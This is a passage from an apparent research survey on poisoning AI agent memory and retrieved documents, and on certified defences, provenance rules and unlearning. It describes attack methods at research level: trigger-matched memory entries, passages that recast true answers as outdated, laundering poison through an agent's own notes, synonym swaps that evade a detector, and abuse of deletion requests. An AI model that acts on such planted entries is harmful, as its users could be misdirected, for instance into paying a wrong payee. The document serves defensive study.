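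A defender can therefore push a poisoned memory entry out of the context at once, without finding it, by adding a few entries that match the query better or by changing the search method. Training has no equivalent of changing the search method.

The two cases are most alike when the attack uses a trigger. Few honest training examples contain a rare trigger phrase, and few honest memory entries closely match a request containing AgentPoison's phrase, so the poisoned items have little competition. Without a trigger, poisoned records have to compete with honest entries on the same subject, and an attacker who also wants each record to look harmless may need several. *MemIncept*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, notes that harmless-looking records are often too weak to change an agent's behaviour alone, and plants a set of them that work together.

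Agents that consolidate their experiences differ because poison can add up in them, as the SkillPoison results showed. The proportion of poison also matters, since OEP was weak in batches of mostly ordinary cases, as the older, percentage-based view of poisoning would predict. But consolidation doesn't always dilute poison. MemPoison's single record still worked 92% of the time after 40 rounds of harmless conversation with consolidation switched on. A likely reason is that a distinct fact about a named thing can pass through a summary intact, whereas a general lesson has to hold up against the other cases in the batch.

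## Guarantees from voting over training data or retrieved entries

A defence that stops every attack its designers tried may still fail against a better one. A certificate is stronger because it proves that no attack using up to a stated amount of poison can change a given output. Most certificates against poisoning rely on voting. If many voters answer a question separately, and each poisoned item can corrupt only one of them, an attacker has to corrupt enough voters to overturn the majority. That number depends on the vote count, no matter how well the poison is designed.

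### One model for each part of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies this idea to training. A hash function, a fixed rule for turning data into a number, assigns each training example to one of k parts. The defender trains a separate model on each part and takes the answer that gets the most votes. An example's part depends only on its own content, so an attacker who inserts a new example can't move the others. Each insertion or removal therefore affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

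Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning answer and n₂ the number for the runner-up. A corrupted model can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The answer cannot change as long as the number of inserted or removed examples is at most

(n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down.

If the runner-up would win a tie, the gap counts as one vote smaller. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may end up in a different part.

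The defender doesn't need a clean copy of the data to use this bound. If the vote gap is 100 with a possibly poisoned dataset and the attacker made fewer than 50 changes, the clean data would have given the same answer. Levine and Feizi also sort the examples within each part before training, so an attacker who controls only the order of the data, as in Shumailov's attacks, gains nothing. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

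Splitting the training data into more parts gives more voters, but each voter learns from fewer examples. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on the harder images of CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which half of the test images still have a guaranteed correct answer.

| Dataset | Parts | Training images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half the test images |
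|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

On MNIST, individual models that were wrong half the time still produced a vote that was right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, when the data was split into 1,000 parts, the vote was wrong on most images even without an attack. The Lethal Dose Conjecture of Wang and colleagues nevertheless implies that this defence is close to the best possible.

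Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, proved that certified learning is possible for any learnable class of problems if the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the training set. They also showed that if the budget grows in proportion to the training set, then for some problems the attacker can make the learner wrong almost every time. An attacker with a fixed number of documents, like the 250 in Souly's experiments, meets the first condition.

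The method is hard to use in practice because it needs many models. Wang and Feizi tried it on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures with up to 16 models. They made each model narrower as the number rose, so training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single full-sized model. Classifying the test images took six to eight times as long. But a vote among 16 models can tolerate at most eight changes to the 1.28 million pictures. To certify a language model against 250 inserted documents, a developer would need at least 500 separately trained models that all gave the same answer, which is hardly practical for pretraining.

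### The nearest entries as voters

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier, one of the oldest learning methods, needs no training. It stores its examples, finds the k most similar to a new case and gives the most common answer among them. This is the closest classical relative of an agent's top-k retrieval. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) showed that the method has a built-in guarantee against poisoning. Each poisoned example can corrupt only one of the k votes, so the answer is safe if the number of poisoned examples is less than half the gap in votes between the top two answers.

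Suppose 1,000 models, each trained on its own part of the data, all name Northstar Travel as the recipient of a payment. An attacker has to insert about 500 examples to change the result. Now suppose the expense assistant retrieves five entries, all naming Northstar, and pays whichever company most of them name. An attacker adds two entries that match the request better and name Harbor Clearing. They push two honest entries out of the top five, but Northstar still wins by three votes to two. A third such entry reverses the result, whether the assistant's store holds a hundred entries or a million.

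A larger training set can supply more voters, but a retrieval system that always takes five entries has only five voters, however large its memory grows. Jia and colleagues got strong guarantees by using 5,000 neighbours, about a twelfth of the MNIST training set. An agent could hardly read that many entries for every request.

They also certified a version in which all examples within a fixed distance of the new case vote. For an agent, each honest note on a subject would then make it harder to attack the others. If 40 notes about payees fell within the distance, an attacker who could only add entries would need about 40 to match them. Sunil and colleagues saw a looser form of this effect when six correct records nearly stopped an attack.

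Both guarantees cover only the stored examples. Jia and colleagues could certify many more answers on CIFAR-10 when they measured similarity with CLIP, a model pre-trained on 400 million captioned images. But they had to assume that nobody had poisoned CLIP. An agent's memory likewise depends on the model that computes its embeddings and the language model that reads the retrieved entries.

### Why reading five entries together is not a vote

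In a real agent, the model reads all the retrieved entries together instead of giving each one a single vote regardless of its content, so one entry can change how the model interprets the others. The entry might give an instruction, or state that Northstar was the recipient until last month and that older notes are out of date. An attack called CorruptRAG does roughly this with a single document, which labels the correct answer as outdated and supplies a false new one.

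No vote gap exists in this case, so the nearest-neighbour certificate doesn't apply. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Two small models from 2023 were given ten passages per question, one of them malicious. If ten voters agreed, a majority vote would survive the corruption of four, but a single passage containing an injected instruction made the models give the attacker's answer to between 66% and 97% of short-answer questions. A passage that only stated a falsehood succeeded 37% to 80% of the time.

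Newer models may resist poisoning better, and honest entries in the context often influence a model, as they did in Sunil's tests. But nobody has proved that honest entries, however many the model reads, will outweigh a single poisoned one.

### Answering from one passage at a time

Xiang and colleagues restored voting with a defence called RobustRAG. It asks the model the same question ten times, each time with a different one of the ten passages, and then combines the answers. A malicious passage can therefore corrupt only one of the ten answers.

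Combining free text is harder than counting labels, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. For short answers, it keeps a keyword by default if the number of answers containing it is at least a fifth of the total or three, whichever is smaller. It then asks the model to answer the question using only the remaining keywords. If nine answers name Northstar and one names Harbor Clearing, the threshold is two and Harbor Clearing is dropped. An agent that retrieved only five entries would need a higher threshold, because a fifth of five is one and a single poisoned answer would meet it.

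For longer answers, where keywords lose too much information, a second version combines the model's predictions one token at a time. It adds up the ten probabilities for each possible next token. No probability exceeds one, so a malicious passage can raise any token's total by at most one.

To certify the keyword version, Xiang and colleagues start from clean passages and work out which keywords would survive any attack, which could never survive, and which the attacker could add or remove. They run the model with every possible combination of keywords from the last group and record the worst answer. If that group has more than about 15 keywords, they count the question as uncertified. The procedure also requires the correct answer, so it can be used to measure a system on test questions but not to check whether an answer is safe when a user receives it.

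On 100 questions about current events from RealtimeQA, the model Mistral-7B answered 69% correctly with ordinary retrieval, 71% with the keyword version of RobustRAG, and 8% without retrieval. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that RobustRAG's answer would stay correct whatever any one of the ten retrieved passages contained. They could not prove this for any answer from ordinary retrieval.

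The 38% is a minimum. Against two actual attacks, RobustRAG answered 72% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer 15% of the time, while ordinary retrieval answered 5% correctly under one attack and 16% under the other. The gap between 38% and 72% may exist because nobody has found the stronger attacks yet or because the proof is too cautious, and we can't tell which from the experiments.

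When the questions were multiple-choice, RobustRAG could simply count votes, and the certified share rose to 71%. An expense assistant that chose from a list of approved payees would be closer to this case than to the free-text one. The guarantee gradually weakened as more passages were poisoned, reaching zero when five of the ten were malicious.

### Other ways to combine the entries

Two later papers object to how RobustRAG combines answers. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue that reducing answers to keywords or token probabilities loses too much information, especially when the answer is long. Like RobustRAG, their system gets a separate answer from each document, but it then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It selects the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked documents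 if two sets are equally large. The language model then reads the selected documents together.

This restores the benefits of reading documents side by side, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic. It requires that at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and that the contradiction checker rarely errs, and the chance of failure shrinks as the number of documents grows. Shen and colleagues rely on experiments for the small numbers of documents that real systems retrieve. The checker can also miss a malicious note that doesn't contradict the others. A note naming Harbor Clearing conflicts with notes naming Northstar, but a note asking the assistant to send a copy of each report to an outside address might not conflict with any of them.

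*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) raises the other objection, that voting passage by passage only works if the search finds many good passages and each is enough to answer the question alone. The paper moves the voting into the search, which avoids the repeated calls to the language model. Its method splits each document into fragments, runs the search with different combinations of fragments, and keeps the documents that appear most often. The guarantee from Deep Partition Aggregation still holds only if the system keeps a single document. When it keeps several, a malicious document can get in without ranking first in most of the searches.

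*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) combines embeddings instead of answers. It retrieves eight texts and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It represents each group as a vector and looks for the group at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the vectors. It then averages the embeddings of that group's three texts, giving more weight to those closest to the question, and the model answers from the average.

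PRA-RAG depends on most groups being free of poisoned texts. One poisoned text appears in 21 of the 56 groups, leaving 35 clean ones. Two poisoned texts leave only 20 clean groups, less than a majority. With these settings, the guarantee covers one poisoned text in eight, whereas a plain vote among eight voters who all agreed before poisoning would tolerate three poisoned voters.

Tan and colleagues prove a bound on the angle through which poisoning can turn the combined embedding, which is also a weaker guarantee than certifying that the model's answer stays the same. In their tests against PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false passages written to rank high in searches, the average bound was between 70 and 80 degrees with Mistral-7B and between 100 and 110 degrees with Vicuna-7B. Two vectors at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so a bound of this size rules out very little.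 To conclude that the chosen group is free of poison, Tan and colleagues also have to assume that groups containing poison lie well apart from the clean ones.

PRA-RAG's measured results are better than its guarantee. With Mistral-7B and one poisoned text in eight, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded in 1% to 3% of tests against PRA-RAG across three sets of questions, compared with 9% to 24% against RobustRAG. Under attack, RobustRAG gave more correct answers than PRA-RAG with Mistral but fewer with Vicuna. PRA-RAG took about six seconds per question, while RobustRAG took about 26.

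A newer certified filter also depends on poisoned texts differing from honest ones. In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) pass each retrieved document through a separate model and compare how the documents change that model's internal state. They prove that the filter keeps only honest documents if these outnumber the poisoned ones and the two kinds produce sufficiently different changes. They acknowledge that some false documents will not differ enough.

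*GuardRAG* (2026) groups similar documents and removes suspicious groups, but it offers no certified guarantee. It becomes less reliable when the search returns only a few poisoned documents, because they don't form a clear pattern. This weakness matters for agent memory, where the MemPoison attack needed only a single record.

### What voting costs an agent

With ten retrieved entries, the keyword version of RobustRAG calls the language model eleven times for one answer. ReliabilityRAG makes the same number of calls and also compares 45 pairs of answers. Each call is short and the calls can run in parallel, so an answer takes less than eleven times as long as it would with a single ordinary call. Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

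Reading entries separately can also prevent a model from finding an answer that depends on several of them. Suppose one note records that a report covers the Lyon trip and another that Northstar booked the Lyon trip. A model needs both notes to work out who should receive the report. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that can be answered from a single passage, and suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones. Another option is to put several passages in each group. With three per group, one version of RobustRAG recovered the seven percentage points of accuracy it had lost on clean RealtimeQA questions, but its guarantee was weaker because it had fewer voters.

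The size of this loss is uncertain. Tan and colleagues ran RobustRAG on HotpotQA, a set of questions designed to require more than one text. Without an attack, accuracy with Vicuna-7B fell from 55% to 44%, which fits the objection, but accuracy with Mistral-7B rose from 55% to 57%. Mistral may have answered some of the questions from its training or from a single text.

These certificates suit long tasks less well than single questions, because they cover one answer at a time, while an agent acts, sees the result and decides what to do next. RobustRAG certified 71% of its answers to multiple-choice questions. If an agent could certify its individual choices at that rate, and the choices were independent, it could certify every step of a five-step task only 18% of the time. Ten isolated copies of the agent may also propose ten different reasonable plans, leaving no majority. Stored procedures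 are even harder to protect, because an agent that loads one skill for a task has only one vote to count.

Memory also weakens the assumption that each poisoned item corrupts one vote. One malicious web page can produce many entries, each with a vote, as in Yang's self-renewing attack. An agent that consolidates its experiences may also mix poisoned and clean ones into a single summary before the vote. A defender would then have to count votes by original source instead of by entry, which requires reliable records of each entry's sources.

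The certificates for retrieval also assume that the collection is fixed and that the defender knows how many of the retrieved items could be poisoned. Sharma (2026) objects in *SMSR* that neither assumption holds for an agent that adds to its memory as it works. Each new session gives the attacker another chance to plant an entry, and three well-placed entries are enough to outvote the assistant's five legitimate notes.

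## Guarantees when the attacker can keep writing

An attacker who can watch the agent and keep writing to its memory can add more poisoned items than any voting certificate allows for. A guarantee against this attacker has to limit how many poisoned items enter the memory or what they can do once they are there.

### A bound on long-run damage

In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) found a certificate for models that update after every example, and it covers attackers who react to the model. Each incoming example has a fixed probability of being poisoned. If it is poisoned, the attacker can look at everything the model has done so far and replace the example with any other from a permitted set. The certificate gives an upper bound on the average harm per step over the long run.

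The proof works like bookkeeping. Choose a function λ that gives every possible state θ of the model a number, roughly the future harm already stored in that state. Suppose that for every state and every permitted poisoned example,

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) ≤ C,

where ℓ(θ) is the harm at this step, θ′ is the next state, and E averages over the chance that the next example is poisoned. Adding up this inequality over many steps cancels all the λ terms except the first and last, so the average harm per step is at most C. The attacker's strategy makes no difference, because the inequality already covers every choice in every state.

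The running estimate of expense claims, for example, moves a tenth of the way towards each new claim. Honest claims are all 100. The attacker controls each claim with a probability of one in ten and can claim at most 200. Let e be the error in the estimate, count e as the harm, and set λ = 10e. On average the next error is at most 0.9e + 1, so the left-hand side is at most e + 10(0.9e + 1) − 10e = 10. The average error therefore cannot exceed 10. No smaller bound would be true, because an attacker who claims 200 at every chance reaches an average error of 10.

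In real problems, it is hard to find a λ that makes C small. Bose and colleagues found one for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. They tested classifiers that tell two image categories apart, and a simple model that scores chatbot replies for helpfulness. With 1% to 5% of the image data poisoned, the attacks they tried always did less harm than the certificate's upper limit. They also used the certificates to choose the models' learning rates, since a poor choice made a model much easier to damage. Deep networks remain an open problem.

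A text memory breaks most of the proof's assumptions. Checking the inequality for every state is feasible when the state is a list of numbers and the update is a short formula, but in an agent a language model writes the update. Memory entries have no limit equivalent to the cap of 200 on a claim. The attacker may also choose when to write, so the poisoning rate isn't fixed, and a store that never deletes anything may not settle into the steady long-run pattern the proof requires. Even a valid bound would be of limited use for an expense assistant, because the average error can be low despite one very large payment to the wrong company.

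### Random subsets of a signed memory

Sharma's SMSR, from June 2026, is designed for text memory and gets its guarantee by counting entries. In its first part, a server signs every entry the agent writes, using a secret key to compute a cryptographic signature from the text, the session and the time. At retrieval, the system ignores entries without a valid signature. This stops an intruder who can write to the database but doesn't have the key. An ordinary user can still get an entry signed by persuading the agent to save it.

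The second part deals with such users. The system retrieves 20 candidates. Five times, it draws five of them at random and has the model answer from those five. A judge, which is another call to a language model, labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns the first answer with the most common label.

Suppose that one of the 20 candidates is poisoned. A draw of five includes it with probability 5/20, or 25%. Assume the worst, that the model repeats the attacker's claim whenever it sees it. For a malicious majority, the poison has to appear in at least three of the five runs, which has probability

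10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 10.4%.

| Poisoned entries among 20 candidates | Chance that a run includes poison | Bound on a malicious majority | Candidates needed to bring the bound to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 44.7% | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 60.1% | 68.4% | 57 |

The draw usefully ignores rank, so text that an attacker has tuned to come first in every search is no more likely to reach the model than the candidate in twentieth place. But the bound rises steeply with each entry the attacker adds, and the proof doesn't limit how many they can add. Sharma relies on outside measures for that, such as quotas on how much each user can write and checks for near-duplicates. The bound also covers only one question at a time. If users asked the same question ten times, a 10.4% risk each time would give about a two-in-three chance of at least one malicious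 answer.

The trials used 15 questions about the policies of a fictional company, such as how large an expense an employee can approve without the finance chief. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a 2025 model. With no defence, one planted entry produced the malicious answer in 93% of scenarios. SMSR reduced this to 8.0% of 450 trials when the store held 20 legitimate entries. When the store held only ten, the attack succeeded in 37.8% of trials with one planted entry and 92.7% with three, so SMSR gives little protection to an agent that has stored few entries so far.

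In a more realistic test, the attacker only talked to the agent, and the agent wrote the poison into its own memory with a valid signature. The poison reached the candidates every time, but with SMSR the attack succeeded in only 5.3% of 150 trials, compared with 65.3% without it. SMSR took ten model calls per question instead of one.

A defence can keep malicious answers rare and still produce few correct ones. If only one of the 20 candidates contains the right answer, each run has a 25% chance of including it, the same as for a single poisoned entry. Most runs would include neither, and the agent would probably reply that it didn't know, which counts as a successful defence in these trials. In Sharma's tests without an attack, SMSR answered 85% of questions correctly, compared with 90% without the random draws. But those tests used the ten-entry store, where each draw covers half the memory.

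### Objections to SMSR's proofs

Sharma also argues, based on an impossibility theorem, that a defence has to record where entries come from. According to the theorem, any deterministic filter that accepts or rejects an entry using only its content and the user's question will let some malicious entry through. A filter that rejects every entry is a counterexample, because it lets nothing through.

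The theorem needs a requirement that the filter be useful, which is easy to add. Suppose one company pays through Northstar Travel and another through Harbor Clearing. A filter that sees only text and must accept the true note at both companies will also accept the false note at both, because each company's true note is false at the other. With this requirement the theorem holds, but it doesn't show that signatures are necessary. SMSR's random draws give a guarantee without checking who wrote an entry, as long as something else keeps the number of poisoned candidates low.

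*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) illustrates the repaired theorem with an experiment. A language model scored memory entries from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and Louck varied the score at which the system blocked them. The strictest setting that allowed every legitimate action let through 25.9% of disguised attacks. The only setting that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action.

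SMSR's bound also has a gap. It assumes that the attacker needs three malicious labels out of five, but a label can be malicious, correct or neither, so two malicious, two correct and one neither make a tie, which the bound does not count. If the clean answers always split in this way and the attacker won every tie, the worst case with one poisoned candidate would be 36.7% instead of 10.4%. The problem is worse with seven runs. Sharma's 7.1% bound for that case assumes that the attacker needs four malicious labels, but three would beat two correct and two neither outright. Returning an answer only when its label has an absolute majority would close the gap. Ties probably mattered little in the trials, where the measured rate with 20 legitimate entries stayed below 10.4%.

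The judge is a more serious weakness. The system counts labels instead of identical answers because malicious answers all repeated one claim, while honest admissions of ignorance came in many wordings and split the vote. On the same runs across 15 scenarios, the attacker won 93.3% of votes by wording and 13.3% by label. But each test scenario specified the malicious answer in advance, and a judge that already knew Harbor Clearing was the wrong payee could have answered the user's question itself. If the judge mistakes a malicious answer for a correct one, that one answer may reach the user, because the system returns the first answer with the winning label. Sharma found that two judges agreed on 97.6% of 84 responses, but both were Claude models and could make the same mistakes.

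### Limiting what an untrusted entry can cause

A signature proves who wrote an entry, but not that the entry is true. In SMSR it doesn't prove who supplied the idea either, because the agent signs whatever a user or web page leads it to save. Louck calls this laundering. An agent may rewrite an untrusted page in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat what the attacker fed into it, or several planted entries may agree and look like independent confirmation.

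In Louck's design, each entry's authority is permanently set by the channel through which it arrived. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action, the agent's own notes can only inform it, and outside content can justify nothing. Anything derived from several sources takes the authority of the least trusted one, so the assistant's summary of the imported expense note is as untrusted as the note itself. An untrusted payee can receive money only if two independent trusted sources confirm the payee or the user approves that particular payment.

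The tests covered eight models from 2024 and 2025. With no defence, the laundered attacks succeeded 68% of the time. With the rule in place, none of the 192 attempts through each channel succeeded, and the agents still carried out every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. In a separate test, removing the confirmation route left successful attacks at zero but cut the share of tasks completed from 96% to 77%.

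Louck also checked the rule with a program that explores every reachable state of a simplified system. It found no violation in any of the 3,270 states of a version with three entries and two sessions. A second check showed that no single step can break the rule, and an argument by hand extends this to memories of any size. (A companion theorem, that no defence based on content can be safe, has the same flaw as Sharma's, because a gate that refuses everything is safe.)

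The guarantee covers consequential actions such as payments, but not answers. A protected assistant would refuse to pay Harbor Clearing but could still name it in the expense summary, with a label showing where the name came from. A colleague who didn't read the label and paid from the summary would complete the attack. The guarantee also depends on the labels being correct and the trusted sources being independent of each other. When the attacker controlled two trusted sources, attacks succeeded 67% of the time.

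A newer design, *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026), controls what the model can read as well as what it can do. The main model sees untrusted memory only as opaque references, and a second model, which has no tools, searches the text. The main model can't read or follow the Harbor Clearing rule until a person or a verifying model has approved its exact wording at a gate. Jiang and colleagues proved two properties for interactions of any length and checked the proofs with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. The first is that every value that reaches a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or approved for that tool. The second is that untrusted text can influence the agent only through what the gate displays.

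When a language model decided what the gate approved, no attack succeeded on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark that plants dormant instructions in memory. When the gate approved everything, at most 10% of attacks succeeded, so other parts of the design also stopped some attacks. However, the benchmark's attacks were not written to fool the gate, and Jiang and colleagues leave that test for later. They define trust as "provenance and authorization, not factual correctness", so a falsehood becomes trusted if the gate approves it. Approvals also last, so once the user has approved Harbor Clearing for one genuine payment, the agent may pay it again for a different report without asking. Louck's approvals can each be used only once, for one payee and one amount.

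Provenance can also count as one factor among several. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, designed a memory for agents on small devices such as robots, where space is short. It ranks each entry by

(V − λH)/b,

where V is its expected usefulness, H its expected harm, b its size in bytes and λ the weight given to harm. Part of H is a provenance term, which depends on whether the entry came from outside, whether it has reinforced itself over several sessions, and how much it resembles an instruction.

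Poisoned entries scored well on usefulness because attackers wrote them to match particular requests. Without the provenance term, injections succeeded 75% to 80% of the time. With it, none succeeded, whether the attacker planted two entries or fifteen. When the attacker could make entries look as if the agent had written them, the success rate rose to 30% with fifteen entries. Wu and colleagues accept that their term is "not a proof of origin", but they also describe the zero success rate as structural. That goes further than the evidence, because the result depends on the term having scored every injected entry in their tests below the threshold. Legitimate entries from other agents pass partly because they don't read like instructions, and a plainly worded false fact might pass for the same reason.

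### Detecting poison by its relevance

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) returns to judging entries by their content, using a feature that the attacker can't easily remove. A poisoned entry has to resemble the victim's question, or the agent won't retrieve it. MEMSAD compares each new entry with recent questions before storing it, and rejects the entry if the similarity is more than two standard deviations above the average for known clean entries. Gowda proves that a small continuous change to an entry's vector cannot lower its similarity to the closest question without also lowering its rank in a search for that question.

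The certificate guarantees detection if the poison matches the targeted question better than every clean reference entry does, by a stated margin, and if the question is a typical one that already appears in the recent history. These conditions exclude much of what an expense assistant would face. The vectors for honest and false notes about payees are likely to be too close together to leave any margin.

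At its standard setting, MEMSAD caught 40% of MINJA's entries and 20% of those from InjecMEM, an attack that needs only one interaction. It caught none of AgentPoison's entries until Gowda calibrated it on questions containing the trigger, and then it caught all of them. It rejected no clean entries. But words don't change continuously, so an attacker who knew the system's settings was able to evade it 80% to 100% of the time by replacing about four or five words per entry with synonyms, with no loss in retrieval. A combination of several defences caught every attack in the main tests, but it gave the most weight to a watermark on legitimate entries, which is another way of recording provenance.

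### Genuine entries that are no longer true

None of these defences guarantees a correct answer. SMSR's random draws come closest, because they limit the chance of a malicious answer. Its signatures restrict who may write to memory, while the rules of Louck and PerMIT restrict what an entry can do once it is there.

The difference matters even without an attacker. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old company rule and its replacement. One old rule, for example, let a single reviewer approve a software release. Two systems returned the old rule even though they had marked it as revoked, and ranked it above the new one in every scenario, although one did so only with its default filter switched off. Across nine models, agents using these two systems acted on the old rule in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. The old rule would pass any provenance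 check because the company did write it.

Removing revoked records before the model could read them brought the rate to zero, whereas telling the models to disregard outdated facts only lowered it to 37.2%. But the filter only removes records marked as revoked. When the researchers stated the rule change in ordinary text and left the systems to notice it, three of the five stored both rules without marking the old one as revoked.

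## Whether deleting the poison undoes the harm

The memory systems in those tests marked the old rules as revoked instead of deleting them, so the rules stayed in memory. An operator who finds the Harbor Clearing rule can delete it, and the Oxford policy post treats this as a major advantage of memory over weights. The post is right that a rule can't be deleted from weights this easily, but whether deleting it from memory undoes the harm depends on what the agent did with the rule before anyone found it.

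### Removing poison from a trained model

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a model, and the standard of success is a model trained without that data. Suppose an algorithm A turns a dataset D into weights, and an operator wants to remove a subset F. By the definition that Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) give in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, an unlearning procedure U is exact if

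U(A(D), F) and A(D without F)

have the same probability distribution. The definition compares distributions because training involves random choices, so even two runs on the same data can give different weights.

The surest procedure is to retrain on the remaining data, which removes the deleted data's influence completely but takes a great deal of computation (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, *Hard to Forget*). In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation by dividing the training data into parts, training a model on each, and retraining only the models whose parts contained unwanted examples (Wang, Wang and colleagues, *Agentic Unlearning*, 2026). Deep Partition Aggregation divides its data in much the same way, and both methods leave each model with less data to learn from.

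Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead. Gradient ascent, one of the simplest, runs training in reverse on the unwanted examples to raise the model's error on them. Other methods also train on the remaining data to protect the model's general ability. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several such methods on poisoned models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* and found that they did not remove the effects of the poison. The methods had done well in earlier evaluations, such as tests of whether an outsider can tell that an example was in the training data. They probably failed here because they work on the poisoned examples, while the harm appears on other inputs. A model could lose its accuracy on 250 poisoned documents and still respond to the trigger it learned from them.

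In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Pawelczyk and colleagues saw some signs that unlearning could be useful but concluded that it was not yet "ready for prime time" and offered limited benefit over retraining. They kept the paper's title when they revised it in January 2026. *MUBox* (2025) reports more mixed results for a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. When the poison was 2,500 or 5,000 mislabelled images, the method l₁-sparsity best combined removal with accuracy, while another method, PGU, could not keep the model accurate at the larger number. Success varied considerably with the type of attack and its setting. Xu and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to late August 2026, still do not accept changed parameters as sufficient evidence that the poison has been removed.

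These tests of image classifiers assume that the operator has identified all the poison. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) study the more realistic case in which the operator has found only some of it. Even retraining from scratch then fails, because the model learns the trigger again from the remaining poison. In Souly's experiments, 250 documents were enough for a backdoor, so if an attacker planted 500 and the operator removed 200, the remaining 300 could still be enough. Schoepf and Foster's method uses only the poisoned examples the operator has found, and it lowers the model's accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it improves on.

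An attacker can also exploit the removal process. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues describe an attacker who adds examples that together have little effect on the model, then requests the removal of some of them so that the rest take effect. The same method could in principle work on agent memory. An attacker might plant a false payee together with a correction, and later ask the agent to forget the correction.

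### The state the agent would have had

Retraining has a much cheaper equivalent for agents, which is to run the session again without the poison. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) base their definition of exact removal on this idea in *Forgetting Without Restarting*. They write the agent's state after step t as

Rₜ = F(Rₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where oₜ is the input at that step, such as a message, a tool result or a memory entry. The state R includes summaries, plans that the agent has not yet carried out, and the cache, which holds intermediate calculations so that the model need not process the whole session again for each answer. Suppose the poison arrives at step τ of a session with T steps. Taking it out of that one input and leaving the other inputs unchanged gives a second, imaginary history. Removal is exact if the agent ends in the state it would have reached in that history.

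Up to step τ the two histories are identical, so the operator can keep everything from that period. After that, as with taint tracking, anything the model wrote may carry the poison's influence, so an operator who cannot trace it word by word has to redo every step from τ onwards. This takes

T − τ + 1

steps. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can guarantee fewer. If the imported note arrives at step 31 of 40, the repair takes ten steps. If it arrives at step 1, the repair takes all 40.

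They tested this method, which they call selective replay, against simpler ones in 280 episodes from three collections of agent tasks. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B. In each episode, the agent received a piece of information and used it in an answer, and often in a summary or plan. They then applied each removal method to a copy of the same state and gave the agent a task, usually one that called for the information.

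| Method | Episodes in which the information came out, by collection | Tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 86%, 100%, 97% | 36 |
| Delete the memory record | 86%, 100%, 97% | 36 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 38%, 72%, 0% | 55 |
| Remove the source text but keep what the agent derived from it | 84%, 94%, 39% | 200 |
| Remove the source and everything derived from it | 0% | 36 |
| Selective replay | 0% | 133 |
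| Restart without the information | 0% | 1,235 |

Deleting the record made no difference. Telling the agent to forget seemed to work better, but the agent revealed the information in all 30 episodes tried from each collection when the researchers asked it six different questions, including what it was supposed to forget. Xu and colleagues call this kind of result behavioural suppression. Removing everything derived from the source stopped the leaks, but it also removed summaries and plans that the agent would have had anyway, so its actions still differed from those of an agent that had never received the information.

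Cutting only the unwanted words out of the cache was worse. The information still came out in 13% to 93% of episodes, because the calculations for the surrounding text already reflected it. The cut also disrupted the agent's actions more than doing nothing. Restrictions on what untrusted text can cause, like those in Louck's design, do not remove the information from the agent's state either. When Yao and colleagues tried one such system, the information still came out through ordinary text in 92% to 100% of episodes.

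Ordinary caching accounts for most of the reduction from 1,235 tokens to 133. It reuses the work done before the information arrived, which alone brings a restart down to 202 tokens. The rest of the reduction depends on knowing which later steps were unrelated to the information. The researchers supplied that knowledge and designed half of the later steps to be unrelated. When all the later steps were related to the information, selective replay used as many tokens as a cached restart.

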